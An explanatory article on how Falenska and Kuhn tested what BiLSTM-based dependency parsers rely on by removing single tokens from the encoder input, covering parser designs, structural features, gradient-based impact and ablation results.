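# Removing tokens from a neural parser's recurrent encoder to test what the parser relies on

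## What does a parser with a recurrent encoder compute, and why is it hard to see what it relies on?

A dependency parser works out the grammatical structure of a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on. Many neural parsers have two parts: an encoder, which turns the sentence into one vector (a list of numbers) per word, and a scorer, which uses two or three of those vectors at a time to choose the links. Each vector also contains information about the surrounding words, so the scorer can draw on words from anywhere in the sentence. This makes the parser more accurate but harder to inspect, because knowing which vectors the scorer used doesn't tell us which words influenced its decision. In *The (Non-)Utility of Structural Features in BiLSTM-based Dependency Parsers*, Falenska and Kuhn (2019) deleted single words from the encoder's input and measured how much worse the parser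 became. Interpreting the results of such a test requires understanding how the trees, the encoder and the two parsers work.

### Dependency trees and how to score them

In the dependency tree of the sentence *The dog chased a small cat yesterday*, arcs run from *chased* to *dog* (labelled "subject"), to *cat* ("object") and to *yesterday* (a time modifier). Each arc runs from a head to its dependent, or child. *The* depends on *dog*, while *a* and *small* depend on *cat*. Every token (a word or punctuation mark) has exactly one head, and the head of *chased* is an artificial root.

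Two children of the same head are siblings, and a word's grandparent is the head of its head. So *small* has *cat* as its head, *a* as its sibling and *chased* as its grandparent. A word's structural context is the words near it in the tree, which may be far away in the sentence. For example, *dog* and *yesterday* are siblings but are five positions apart.

Researchers evaluate parsers on treebanks, collections of sentences that come with correct trees. Suppose a parser attaches *yesterday* to *cat*, and attaches *dog* to *chased* but with the label "object". Six of the seven tokens have the right head, which gives an unlabeled attachment score (UAS) of 85.7. Five of those also have the right label, so the labeled attachment score (LAS) is 71.4. Falenska and Kuhn use LAS, the stricter measure.

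### The recurrent encoder

Kiperwasser and Goldberg (2016) introduced the encoder in *Simple and Accurate Dependency Parsing Using Bidirectional LSTM Feature Representations*. Cross and Huang (2016) independently arrived at nearly the same design in *Incremental Parsing with Minimal Features Using Bi-Directional LSTM*. The encoder spread quickly, and the ten best systems in a 2018 parsing competition all used it, according to de Lhoneux, Ballesteros and Nivre (2019) in *Recursive Subtree Composition in LSTM-Based Dependency Parsing*.

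The parser starts with an input vector x_i for each token. In Falenska and Kuhn's parsers, x_i joins a 100-number vector for the word form to a 20-number vector for its part of speech (noun, verb and so on). The input vector contains no context, so *cat* as a noun has the same one in every sentence.

Context enters through an LSTM, short for long short-term memory network. An LSTM goes through a sequence one vector at a time and keeps a running summary, which it updates at each step from the old summary and the new vector. Learned gates control how much of the old summary survives. A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, consists of two of these, one running from left to right and the other from right to left. The encoder state of token i, written v_i, joins the two summaries at that token:

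v_i = LSTM_forward(x_1, …, x_i) ∘ LSTM_backward(x_n, …, x_i)

Here n is the length of the sentence, and ∘ means placing one vector after the other. For *cat*, the forward half summarises *The dog chased a small cat* and the backward half summarises *yesterday* and *cat*. The state of *cat* therefore depends on all seven input vectors, as do the other six states. Kiperwasser and Goldberg describe this as an "infinite" window around each word.

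Their parsers, like Falenska and Kuhn's, stack two such layers, and the second takes the joined states of the first as input. The second layer's states can no longer be split into a part about the left context and a part about the right, because the layer's inputs already contain information from both sides.

The formula allows every input vector to influence every state, but how much each one does depends on training. The encoder and the scorer are trained together. When the parser makes a mistake on a training sentence, the correction passes back through the scorer to the LSTMs and the input vectors. The states come to contain whatever information helped reduce parsing errors. Nobody specifies what that information should be, and the individual numbers in a state have no assigned meaning.

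### Two parsers on one encoder

Falenska and Kuhn built two parsers on this encoder, both close to Kiperwasser and Goldberg's originals. Faleńska's *IMSnPars* is the public code.

The transition-based parser builds the tree step by step. At each step it is in some configuration, which consists of a stack of words in progress, a buffer of unread words, and the arcs built so far. The top word of the stack is s0, the word below it s1, and the first word of the buffer b0. An added L or R stands for the leftmost or rightmost child, so s0L is the leftmost child of s0. The parser follows the arc-standard system, in which every new arc joins s0 and s1:

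- SHIFT moves b0 onto the stack.
- LEFT-ARC makes s1 a child of s0 and takes s1 off the stack.
- RIGHT-ARC makes s0 a child of s1 and takes s0 off the stack.

Falenska and Kuhn add a SWAP action, which reorders words so that the parser can also build trees with crossing arcs.

Partway through the example, the stack holds *chased* and *cat*, the buffer holds *yesterday*, and the parser has already attached *The*, *dog*, *a* and *small*. So s0 is *cat*, s1 is *chased*, b0 is *yesterday*, s0L is *a* and s1L is *dog*. The correct action is RIGHT-ARC. If the sentence had continued *with a long tail* instead, RIGHT-ARC would have been a mistake, because it would have removed *cat* from the stack before *cat* could receive its remaining child. Cross and Huang give this as their reason for including the next unread word.

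To choose an action, the parser joins the encoder states of s0, s1 and b0 and passes them to a small feed-forward network, which returns a score for each possible action. The parser takes the highest-scoring action and never undoes it. The network does not receive the states of *a* and *dog* or any record of the arcs already built.

Kiperwasser and Goldberg's version used four states (the fourth was s2, the third word on the stack) and a slightly different action system, arc-hybrid. The cut to three rests on Shi, Huang and Lee (2017), in *Fast(er) Exact Decoding and Global Training for Transition-Based Dependency Parsing*, who took states away until accuracy collapsed. These are their unlabeled scores on English development data for three action systems:

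| States given to the scorer | Arc-standard | Arc-hybrid | Arc-eager |
|---|---|---|---|
| s2, s1, s0, b0 | 93.95 | 94.08 | 93.92 |
| s1, s0, b0 | 94.13 | 94.08 | 93.91 |
| s0, b0 | 54.47 | 94.03 | 93.92 |
| b0 | 47.11 | 52.39 | 79.15 |

Arc-standard needs three states, and the other two systems need two. Shi and colleagues conjecture that without s1, an arc-standard parser lacks information about several of its possible actions at once, while an arc-hybrid parser lacks it for only one, though they saw no concrete way to test this. The drop from 94.13 to 54.47 also seems to reflect a limit of the encoder. The encoder runs before parsing begins and has no access to the stack, so the state of s0 can't directly mark which word is currently s1, though it may well carry traces of that word because both are in the same sentence.

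Small sets of states also make it practical to search over all sequences of actions instead of taking the best action at each step. *Combining Global Models for Parsing Universal Dependencies* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a system whose transition-based parsers used two states per decision. The system came second in a competition over 81 test treebanks.

Falenska and Kuhn's graph-based parser has no stack and no sequence of actions. It considers every ordered pair of words as a possible head h and dependent d, joins their two encoder states, and passes them to a feed-forward network (MLP) for a score. The score of a whole tree is the sum over its arcs:

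score(tree) = Σ MLP(v_h ∘ v_d)

A standard algorithm by Jason Eisner then finds the highest-scoring tree without crossing arcs. This parser scores the arc from *chased* to *yesterday* using only the states of those two words. It doesn't explicitly use the fact that *chased* also has *cat* as a child.

### What structural features used to add

Using so few features would have seemed unwise a few years earlier. Parsers without neural encoders relied on handwritten features, many of them from the partly built tree, such as "the top of the stack is this word and its leftmost child is that one". Zhang and Nivre (2011), in *Transition-based Dependency Parsing with Rich Non-local Features*, extended a parser that already had some of these. They added the distance between s0 and b0, the number of children each had, further details of their heads and children, second-leftmost and second-rightmost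 children, and the set of labels on their children. Accuracy on the English test set rose from 91.4 to 92.9 UAS, while speed fell from 50 sentences per second to 29.

Kiperwasser and Goldberg reached 93.1 UAS on English with four encoder states and no features from the tree. They used a different conversion of the treebank into dependencies, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. They suggested that the encoder was "capable of estimating a lot of the missing information", but did not investigate further. They also offered an extended set of eleven states, which adds the leftmost and rightmost children of s0, s1 and s2 and the leftmost child of b0. This raised UAS on English by 0.1 points, or by 0.3 with word vectors pretrained on other text. Falenska and Kuhn remark that other researchers adopted the extended set without questioning its usefulness.

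Falenska and Kuhn did question it. They trained each parser with and without structural features on ten treebanks: nine from the Universal Dependencies collection, chosen for variety among languages, plus the English Penn Treebank. For each treebank they averaged six training runs with different random seeds. The test-set averages were:

| Parser | States given to the scorer | LAS |
|---|---|---|
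| Transition-based, simple | s0, s1, b0 | 76.43 |
| Transition-based, with structural features | the same, plus s2 and seven children | 75.56 |
| Graph-based, simple | head, dependent | 77.74 |
| Graph-based, with structural features | head, dependent, sibling | 77.89 |

The parser in the last row is second-order, meaning it scores pairs of neighbouring arcs from the same head. For *chased* and *yesterday*, it would also receive the state of *cat*. The gain of 0.15 was statistically significant on two of the ten treebanks.

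The extra features made the transition-based parser worse, significantly so on seven treebanks. Falenska and Kuhn think error propagation may be the cause. After its first mistake, a greedy parser is in configurations unlike those it was trained on, and a scorer that uses eleven states from such a configuration has more ways to go wrong than one that uses three. Consistent with this, the parser with extra features fell further behind on long arcs, which earlier mistakes are more likely to affect.

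These results don't yet show that the encoder is responsible, since structural features might have stopped being useful for neural scorers of any kind. Falenska and Kuhn therefore also trained the parsers without the BiLSTM, passing the context-free input vectors straight to the scorer. They began the transition-based parser with s0 alone and added one position at a time. Adding s0L, the leftmost child of s0, raised LAS by 5.15 points on average, and adding s1R raised it by a further 1.12. Because s0L was the first child added, its 5.15 points include any gain it shares with positions added later. With the BiLSTM, no position beyond s0, s1 and b0 improved the parser, but leaving out b0 lowered its score by almost 6 points.

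The graph-based comparison gave the same result. To make the comparison fair for the models without a BiLSTM, Falenska and Kuhn gave all of them extra surface features: the distance between head and dependent, and the words up to two positions away from either. Even so, the second-order parser beat the simple one by 0.81 LAS without the BiLSTM, but by only 0.07 with it, which was not significant. The models without a BiLSTM also scored well below those with one, whatever features they had, so the encoder evidently supplies more information than the hand-picked positions do.

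Falenska and Kuhn call the structural features redundant, which is probably a little too strong. Fonseca and Martins (2020), in *Revisiting Higher-Order Dependency Parsers*, tested second-order features for siblings and grandparents on 19 treebanks. The overall gains were small, and accuracy fell on some small treebanks, but second-order parsers did consistently better on sentences of more than ten tokens and on arcs longer than four. They also got every head right in 51.1% of sentences, against 49.1% without these features. Part of this gain remained when the parser also received vectors from BERT, a large encoder pretrained on unlabelled text. Yang and Tu (2021), in *Combining (Second-Order) Graph-Based and Headed-Span-Based Projective Dependency Parsing*, likewise report a slight improvement with BERT, from 91.82 to 92.00 LAS over twelve languages. A recurrent encoder seems to make up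 for most of the missing structural context, but less fully in long and complicated sentences.

### Why the source of the context stays hidden

The comparisons show that a parser with an encoder does about as well without an explicit vector for the left child of s0. More than one kind of encoder would produce this result, so it does not show that the state of s0 contains information about that child.

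In the earlier example, when *cat* is s0, its state in one trained encoder might depend heavily on the input vector of *a*, its leftmost child. In another encoder, it might hardly depend on *a*, because the adjective before *cat* and the adverb after it already make it very likely that the noun phrase is complete. Adding an explicit vector for *a* would help little with either encoder, and the two parsers could have identical LAS. Kiperwasser and Goldberg's word "estimating" fits both encoders.

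The added features are also less specific than their names suggest. In the parsers with a BiLSTM, the vector for s0L is an encoder state that contains traces of the whole sentence, so if adding it brings no gain, we learn little about the single word *a*. In the transition-based parser, the measured effect of the added states also combines any benefit with the harm they do after the parser has made a mistake.

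Removing part of the encoder gives some indication of what the parser relies on. Cross and Huang trained their parser with only one direction of the BiLSTM. On English development data, LAS fell from 91.01 to 88.72 without the backward LSTM and to 88.39 without the forward one, so context on both sides matters. de Lhoneux and colleagues did the same for nine languages and found that removing the backward LSTM did more damage on average, especially in Chinese and Japanese, where heads tend to follow their dependents.

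De Lhoneux and colleagues also tried giving the parser explicit information about the tree in another form. Each time the parser attached a child, it computed a new vector for the head's subtree and appended this to the head's encoder state. This brought no reliable gain with a full BiLSTM. When they removed the forward LSTM, the subtree vectors recovered a substantial part of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the forward LSTM normally carries much of the same information as the subtrees already built. But removing the forward LSTM removes the context from all the words to the left at once, so this result cannot separate the effect of s0's left child from that of an unrelated word next to it.

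To do that, an experimenter has to interfere with one word's contribution to the encoder without changing the scorer's list of positions. Falenska and Kuhn removed the token from the encoder's input and recomputed all the states without it.

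## How is one token removed from the encoder?

In the sentence *The letter from Paris arrived late*, under the Universal Dependencies scheme, *The* and *Paris* depend on *letter*, *from* depends on *Paris*, and *letter* and *late* depend on *arrived*. At one point the transition-based parser has *letter* (s1) and *arrived* (s0) at the top of its stack and *late* (b0) in its buffer. It has already attached *The* and *Paris* to *letter*. The correct action is LEFT-ARC, which makes *letter* a child of *arrived*.

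The scorer receives the encoder states of *letter*, *arrived* and *late*, each of which may contain information about *Paris*. To test whether that information helps, Falenska and Kuhn delete *Paris* from the encoder's input and recompute the states from *The letter from arrived late*. The deletion affects only the encoder. *Paris* is still the right child of *letter* in the partly built tree, the parser still has to find heads for all six tokens, and all six still count toward the LAS.

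### The procedure

The experimenter first chooses a structural position to test, such as s1R, the rightmost child of s1. Falenska and Kuhn chose the positions to which the parser's scores were most sensitive. For each position they trained a new parser, which goes through these steps at every decision:

1. Read s0, s1 and b0 from the current configuration.
2. Find the token at the chosen position, and call its place in the sentence j. If the position is empty, use the ordinary encoder states and go to step 4.
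3. Delete x_j from the input sequence and run the BiLSTM over the remaining n − 1 vectors.
4. Join the states of s0, s1 and b0 and pass them to the scorer, as usual.
5. Carry out an action (the correct one in training, the highest-scoring one in evaluation), put x_j back, and move on to the next configuration.

The ordinary state of token i is BiLSTM(x_1..x_n, i). The state recomputed without token j is

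v_i^(−j) = BiLSTM(x_1..x_n without x_j, i)

Here i is still the token's position in the original sentence. After *Paris* (token 4) is removed, *arrived* is still token 5, even though its vector is now fourth in the sequence. The scorer's input changes from v_5 ∘ v_2 ∘ v_6 to v_5^(−4) ∘ v_2^(−4) ∘ v_6^(−4).

Each removal lasts for a single decision. The parser needs twelve actions for this sentence, a SHIFT and an arc for each token, with the last arc linking *arrived* to the artificial root. A test of s1R removes a token at only one of these twelve decisions, because *letter* is the only token that has a right child while it is s1. The scorer receives ordinary states at the other eleven, so *Paris* was present when the parser attached it to *letter*, and that earlier action helped to produce the current configuration. The fall in LAS therefore depends on how often a position is filled and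 on how much harm each removal does.

In training, the configurations come from the correct tree, so s1R is always a true child of s1. In evaluation, they come from the parser's own earlier actions. If the parser has failed to attach *Paris* to *letter*, there is no s1R to remove at this point.

Some positions can hold several tokens. For example, Falenska and Kuhn test the left children of s0 or s1 other than the leftmost. In *The long handwritten letter from Paris arrived late*, both *long* and *handwritten* are in this position when *letter* is s1. Falenska and Kuhn pick one of them at random, so the parser loses at most one word per decision. Removing both would make it hard to compare this position with s1R, since any difference might be due to the number of missing words.

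Which word occupies a position also depends on the treebank's conventions. In the Stanford Dependencies version of the English Penn Treebank, which Falenska and Kuhn use, *from* is the child of *letter* and *Paris* is the child of *from*. There, s1R is *from*, and removing it leaves the encoder with *The letter Paris arrived late*. Falenska and Kuhn's analysis pools the development sets of all ten treebanks, so their result for s1R mixes removals of prepositions and nouns.

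In the graph-based parser, the token removed for each possible head-dependent pair might be a sibling, a child of the dependent, or the grandparent. The parser only has a tree after scoring every pair, so Falenska and Kuhn look up these relations in the correct tree. For the pair *arrived* and *late*, the sibling is *letter*, and the scorer receives v_5^(−2) ∘ v_6^(−2).

This test is less clean because the correct tree now determines which token is removed. A six-token sentence has 36 candidate pairs (each token could depend on any of the other five or on the root), and 30 of them are wrong. Falenska and Kuhn don't say what counts as a sibling or grandparent for a wrong pair. If the pattern of removals differs between right and wrong pairs, a parser trained on it could learn about the correct tree from the removals themselves, which would make the measured drops too small.

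### What happens to the remaining states

In an encoder with one layer, removing *Paris* would change half of each state and leave the other half as it was:

| State | Words behind the forward half | Words behind the backward half |
|---|---|---|
| *letter* | *The letter* (unchanged) | *late arrived Paris from letter* becomes *late arrived from letter* |
| *arrived* | *The letter from Paris arrived* becomes *The letter from arrived* | *late arrived* (unchanged) |
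| *late* | *The letter from Paris arrived late* becomes *The letter from arrived late* | *late* (unchanged) |

Falenska and Kuhn's encoder has two layers, and the scorer receives the second layer's states. Removing a token changes one half of every first-layer state, so both halves of every second-layer state change.

An LSTM computes each new summary from the previous one, so deleting *Paris* changes the other states in ways beyond removing its contribution. The forward LSTM now computes its summary at *arrived* from the one at *from*, and a preposition directly before a verb is an unusual sequence. The deletion also reduces the distance between *letter* and *arrived* from three positions to two, a side effect that Falenska and Kuhn point out. The remaining *from* is enough to suggest that *letter* had something attached to it.

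### Why setting an encoder state to zero is not enough

Encoding the full sentence once and then replacing the state of *Paris* with zeros would take less computation, but it would have no effect in the example. The scorer uses only the states of *letter*, *arrived* and *late*, which would still contain information about *Paris*.

Setting the state of *letter* to zero would have an effect that is hard to interpret. The scorer would lose its main source of information about *letter*, but also whatever that state contained about the other five words. The state of *arrived* would still contain some information about *letter*.

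An experimenter could also set the first-layer state of *Paris* to zero before the second layer runs, which would change what the scorer receives. But by then the first layer has already mixed information about *Paris* into the states of neighbouring words. For example, the forward half of the state for *arrived* summarises a sequence that includes *Paris*. The input sequence is the only place where a single vector holds everything the encoder receives about *Paris*.

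Even this holds only if the input vectors contain no context, as is the case in the 2019 parsers. *Integrating Graph-Based and Transition-Based Dependency Parsers in the Deep Contextualized Era* (Falenska, Björkelund and Kuhn, 2020) describes a later parser that adds to each x_i a vector from ELMo, a recurrent encoder pretrained on other text. ELMo computes these vectors from the whole sentence, so the input vector of *letter* would already contain traces of *Paris*. Deleting x_4 would leave those traces in place unless the experimenter also reran ELMo on the shorter sentence.

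### An earlier method: representation erasure

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) had already used deletion to study neural language models in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They set individual numbers in a word vector or individual units inside a network to zero, and also erased whole words. Most of the models they tested classified words or texts, such as one that rated the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale.

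Their measure of importance starts from S(e), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label of a text e. This is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is wrong. The importance of a word w is the relative increase in S when the word is missing, averaged over the test texts that contain it:

I(w) = average of [S(e without w) − S(e)] / S(e)

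The paper prints the formula with the opposite sign, but the reported scores follow this version. If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.5, the word's importance in that text is about 5.6.

In a BiLSTM trained on film reviews, *masterpiece* had the highest importance, at 104, but it scored only 3.3 in a simpler recurrent network without gates. Li and colleagues think the gates help an LSTM to focus on words that express sentiment. They may be right, but the measure also gives higher scores to confident models, because it divides by S(e). A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.9 gives an importance of about 9.5, more than a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 does.

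Importance can also be negative, meaning that the model does better without the word. One review recommended a film with the words "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", and erasing *skip* made the BiLSTM more likely to classify the review as positive. Falenska and Kuhn's measure can't identify such cases because it uses the total change in LAS, where helpful and harmful removals partly cancel out.

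Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's label. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to choose which words to delete, rewarding it more when it changed the label with fewer deletions. In hotel reviews, the deleted words were often about the relevant aspect of the hotel, such as its rooms or location. Because this method can remove several words together, it can find groups of words that support the same decision, which removing one word at a time may miss.

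Li and colleagues delete a particular word, such as *masterpiece*, once for the whole classification. Falenska and Kuhn instead remove whichever word is in a given tree position, and that word changes as the parser moves through the sentence. In a test of s0L on the example, the encoder's input lacks *The* at two of the decisions, *from* at another and *letter* at two more.

The two studies also differ in whether they retrain the model. Li and colleagues erase words from a trained model that they keep fixed (an evaluation-time ablation), while Falenska and Kuhn train a new parser with the removals in place (a retrained ablation). One of Li and colleagues' experiments suggests how much this can matter. Models using GloVe, a common set of pretrained word vectors, depended heavily on one of the 50 numbers in each vector. When Li and colleagues removed that number and retrained, the models came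 to depend on another one, and with both removed, the retrained models performed as well as before.

### What the recomputation costs

Ordinary parsing is fast because the encoder runs only once per sentence. Kiperwasser and Goldberg run each LSTM from one end of the sentence to the other and keep its state at every token, so encoding time grows in proportion to sentence length. The scorer then looks up the states it needs. When a token is removed, the states depend on the decision being scored, so one set is no longer enough.

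A two-layer BiLSTM takes 100 steps to encode a 25-token sentence, one for each token in each direction and layer. The transition-based parser makes about 50 decisions on that sentence, or more if it uses SWAP. Re-encoding the sentence without one token takes 96 steps, so doing this at each of 50 decisions takes 4,800 steps, 48 times as many as encoding the full sentence once.

But many of these encodings are identical. Removing one token at a time from a 25-token sentence gives 25 shortened sentences, so with the full sentence there are at most 26 distinct encodings. In general, a sentence of n tokens has at most n + 1, however many decisions the parser makes and whichever tokens are picked at random. A program can compute each encoding when it is first needed and store it, which takes at most 100 + 25 × 96 = 2,500 steps for 25 tokens.

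That is still 25 times the ordinary cost, and only about half the cost of recomputing every time, because the parser makes no more than about two decisions per token to begin with. Many positions cost much less, since they are often empty or hold the same token for several decisions. These are the figures for the twelve decisions in *The letter from Paris arrived late*, assuming the parser makes no mistakes and the artificial root can't be removed:

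| Position tested | Decisions with a removal | Tokens removed | Encodings needed, including the full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1R | 1 | *Paris* | 2 |
| s1L | 4 | *The*, *letter* | 3 |
| s0L | 5 | *The*, *from*, *letter* | 4 |
| s0 | 11 | all six | 7 |

Only the test of s0 reaches the maximum of n + 1. A program could save up to another quarter of the work on each shortened sentence by reusing the unchanged halves of the first-layer states.

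Storing encodings saves far more steps in the graph-based parser, which scores n² pairs. A 25-token sentence has 625 pairs, and encoding it afresh for each would take 60,000 steps, against the same maximum of 2,500 with storage. Removing tokens also slows the scorer. Kiperwasser and Goldberg multiply each word's state by the scorer's weights once as a possible head and once as a possible dependent, then reuse the results for every pair that contains the word. With removal, *arrived* has a different state for each missing token, so the parser can reuse a result only among pairs that lack the same token.

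Stored encodings are valid only while the encoder's weights stay the same. The weights never change during evaluation. During training, Kiperwasser and Goldberg update them only at the end of a sentence, and only after collecting at least 50 non-zero losses, which can take several sentences. A loss here is a penalty for a decision that was wrong or right by too small a margin. A parser trained this way can use its stored encodings for a whole sentence, but has to compute new ones after each update. It also has to keep all the encodings it used in memory until the update, because the corrections pass back through each of them.

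During training, both pairs of researchers use word dropout, which randomly replaces some words, mostly rare ones, with an unknown-word marker. A word that occurs once in the training data has a 20% chance of being replaced each time. The program has to make these random replacements only once per sentence so that the stored encodings differ only in the missing token. If it made new replacements for every encoding, *letter* might be present at one decision and replaced at the next.

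Falenska and Kuhn describe recalculating the states for every configuration and don't mention storing them. They also needed a separate parser for each position, and encodings from one parser can't be reused in another. An evaluation-time ablation would take much less computation, because one trained parser and one set of n + 1 encodings per sentence would serve for every position. Removing two tokens at a time would take more computation in either case. A sentence of 25 tokens has 300 possible pairs, which raises the maximum from 26 encodings to 326.

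### Removing s0, s1 or b0 itself

The procedure has a problem when the scorer takes the removed token's own vector as input. Suppose the removed token is s0, which is *arrived* in the example. The BiLSTM then produces no state for *arrived*, so v_5^(−5) doesn't exist, but the scorer still requires a vector for s0.

Falenska and Kuhn ran this test. They write that they removed these tokens "only from the BiLSTM layer (although they are still used as features)", but they don't explain which vector the scorer received, and there are at least two possibilities.

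They may have given the scorer the context-free input vector x_5, as they did for all tokens in their parsers without a BiLSTM. Input vectors are shorter than encoder states, so the scorer would need a different input size, but this is possible when they train a new parser for each test. If so, the test removes *arrived* from the states of *letter* and *late*, and also removes all context from the vector for *arrived*.

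Alternatively, they may have kept the state v_5 computed from the full sentence and recomputed only the states of *letter* and *late*. The scorer would then lose much less, because it would still have the complete state for *arrived*, including traces of the other five words. It would lack only the information about *arrived* that the other two states had contained.

Falenska and Kuhn suggest that when the state of s0 is recomputed without s1, the parser may lose information about the distance between the two. This confirms that they recomputed the states of the remaining tokens, but it fits both readings. The short description released with Falenska's parser, IMSnPars, doesn't cover the removal experiment, and the 2020 paper by Falenska and colleagues uses the same basic design but doesn't repeat the test. On the first reading, a large drop for s0 could come mostly from context missing from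 its own vector, so it would be risky to compare the drops for s0, s1 and b0 directly with those for children such as s0L and s1R.

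## What happened when tokens were removed from two dependency parsers?

Falenska and Kuhn used gradients, which measure how sensitive a trained network is to each of its inputs, to decide which positions to test. Gradients also show, without removing any tokens, which words influence the encoder states and the parser's decisions. They then removed tokens to test whether accuracy depends on those words.

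Both analyses pool the development sets of the ten treebanks and use one trained model per language. One treebank is the Penn Treebank, and the other nine are in Ancient Greek, Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, Hebrew, Korean, Russian and Swedish. The parsers do much better on some treebanks than on others. For example, the simple transition-based parser's test LAS ranges from 64.39 on Korean to 90.25 on the Penn Treebank. Falenska and Kuhn report that the numbers in the two analyses also vary between languages, but that the general trends are the same.

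### Measuring sensitivity with gradients

In *The letter from Paris arrived late*, the derivative of the state of *arrived* with respect to one number in the input vector of *Paris* measures how much the state changes when that number changes very slightly. The derivative is close to zero if the state hardly changes and large if it changes a lot. Training uses the same kind of derivatives, so an experimenter can easily get them from an existing parser.

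The idea of using gradients this way comes from Gaddy, Stern and Klein (2018), in *What's Going On in Neural Constituency Parsers?* A constituency parser groups the words of a sentence into nested phrases instead of linking individual words. Their parser scored each possible phrase using the outputs of a BiLSTM at the phrase's two ends. To find out how far from those ends the information came, they picked one number at random from each output vector, computed its gradient with respect to every input vector, and averaged the sizes of the gradients by distance. The closest words had the largest effect, but inputs 40 words away still had substantial gradients.

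Gaddy and colleagues also trained new parsers in which the LSTM ran only over a small window around each end of the phrase, because a gradient above zero doesn't prove that a distant word helps the parser. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the parser finds. With a window of three words, F1 on the development set was 89.92, compared with 92.22 for the full model. Another version kept the distant words but shuffled them. It was substantially more accurate than the version that cut them off, but less accurate than the full model, so the full model was using some information about their order.

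Falenska and Kuhn follow the same plan of gradients first and retrained ablations second, but they sort words by their place in the tree and remove one at a time. Their gradient measure is called impact. For an encoder state v and a token i, it is

impact(v, i) = 100 × ‖∂v/∂x_i‖ / Σ_j ‖∂v/∂x_j‖

∂v/∂x_i contains the derivative of every number in v with respect to every number in x_i. The double bars stand for the l2 norm, which combines these derivatives into one number by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Dividing each norm by the sum of the norms over all tokens j gives a percentage. Suppose the norms for the state of *arrived* were 0.4 for *The*, 1.2 for *letter*, 0.6 for *from*, 0.4 for *Paris*, 2.0 for *arrived* itself and 0.4 for *late*. They add up to 5, so *letter* would have an impact of 24% and *Paris* 8%.

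The percentages add up to 100, so they have to be interpreted relative to the length of the sentence. If all tokens had equal impact, each would have 16.7% in a sentence of six tokens but only 2.5% in one of 40. The measure also ignores the direction of an effect, so a token that pushes the parser towards the correct action can have the same impact as one that pushes it away.

### Which words influence an encoder state

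Falenska and Kuhn computed the impact of every word on every encoder state in the development sets. They grouped the values by the distance between the word and the state's token, and within each distance by whether the word was the token's head, child, grandparent, sibling or none of these.

A word's distance from the token affected its impact most, but even words 15 or more positions away had some impact. At a given distance, words close to the token in the dependency tree had more impact than others. In the transition-based parser, the average word five positions away had an impact below 2.5%. Children and siblings at that distance were slightly above the average, while heads and grandparents had an impact of about 5%. The graph-based parser showed a similar pattern, except that heads had less impact when they were right next to the token and much more when they were at least ten positions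 away.

So the states depend more on a token's relatives in the tree than distance alone would predict. This could mean that the encoder has inferred the tree, but heads and grandparents are often verbs or nouns, and a parser might be more sensitive to verbs wherever they occur. Comparing heads with other words of the same part of speech at the same distance would help separate these explanations, but Falenska and Kuhn compare words only by distance and relation.

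Falenska and colleagues used the measure again in 2020, on thirteen treebanks, and looked separately at words to the left and right of the token. In the graph-based parser, heads had about the same impact on either side. In the transition-based parser, heads stood out from other words more clearly on the left. This makes sense, since the parser has yet to process most of the words to the right.

They then trained the two parsers together on one shared encoder. Distant heads on the right gained impact on the shared states, and the transition-based parser's LAS rose from 84.60 to 85.02 on average. The biggest gain, 1.28 points, was on Turkish, where 63% of arcs have the head on the right. This is some evidence that impact tracks information the parser can use, although sharing an encoder also changes much else about training. These later parsers also had ELMo vectors in their input, so some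 of the impact attributed to a word may come from its neighbours.

### Which words influence a decision

A word can affect an encoder state without affecting what the parser does with that state, so Falenska and Kuhn also computed each word's impact on the scorer's output. They replaced v in the formula with the score of the action or arc that the parser chose, and grouped the words by their position relative to that decision.

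In the transition-based parser, s0, s1 and b0 had the highest impact, as expected, since the scorer receives their states directly. s1R (the rightmost child of s1) and s0L (the leftmost child of s0) came next, ahead of b1 (the second word in the buffer), even though b1 is present at far more decisions. s1R and s0L had also helped most as explicit features in the parsers without a BiLSTM. Some positions outside Kiperwasser and Goldberg's extended feature set also had a high impact, such as the left children of s0 other than the leftmost.

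In the graph-based parser, the head and the dependent had by far the highest impact on the score of their arc. Siblings and the dependent's children were among the three groups with the next highest impact. The children had more impact than unrelated words right next to the head or dependent, even though such neighbours are more common. Because siblings were both frequent and high in impact, Falenska and Kuhn expected them to be very important for accuracy.

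### Accuracy after removing a token

Falenska and Kuhn present the scores of the parsers trained with removals in a bar chart without printed values. The chart has an axis from 60 to 80 LAS and a line for the intact parser. Readers can see the order of the largest drops but not their exact sizes.

In the transition-based parser, removing s0, s1 or b0 from the encoder visibly lowered accuracy, perhaps partly because the parser lost information about distance. Among the other positions, removing s0L and s1R caused the largest drops. Removing one of the inner children (a left child of s0 other than the leftmost, or a right child of s1 other than the rightmost) also lowered accuracy, although these positions are often empty. Removing s2R, the rightmost child of the third word on the stack, made almost no difference.

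Two short sentences suggest why s1R and s0L might matter so much. In *Mary called him a liar*, the parser reaches a point where *called* is s1, *liar* is s0, and *him* is already attached to *called*. It must then attach *liar* to *called* too, with the label for a complement that describes the object. Without *him*, the encoder receives *Mary called a liar*, where *liar* would simply be the object. The parser might still choose the right head, but it could easily choose the wrong label, which LAS would count as an error.

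In *I know she left*, the parser has to attach *left* (s0) to *know* (s1). Universal Dependencies has one label for a complement clause with its own subject and another for a clause that takes its subject from outside the clause. Here the subject is *she* (s0L), so removing s0L takes away the word that decides between the two labels. Falenska and Kuhn don't break the drops down by type of error, so we can't tell how often such cases caused them. Comparing labeled and unlabeled scores would have been a simple way to find out how much of each drop came from labels alone.

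In the graph-based parser, removing siblings caused the largest drop, as the impact values suggested. Removing grandparents and removing the dependent's children caused the next two largest. This order roughly matches how often each position occurs. In *The letter from Paris arrived late*, four of the six arcs have a sibling, because *The* and *Paris* are siblings and so are *letter* and *late*. Only three of the six dependents have children, and three have a real word as their grandparent.

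For the graph-based parser, Falenska and Kuhn used different trees to identify siblings, children and grandparents in the gradient and removal analyses. The gradient analysis covered only the arcs the parser chose and used the tree it predicted, while the removal analysis used the correct tree. When the parser gets the structure wrong, a word can therefore count as a sibling in one analysis but not in the other. The transition-based parser doesn't have this problem because both analyses take the positions from its configuration.

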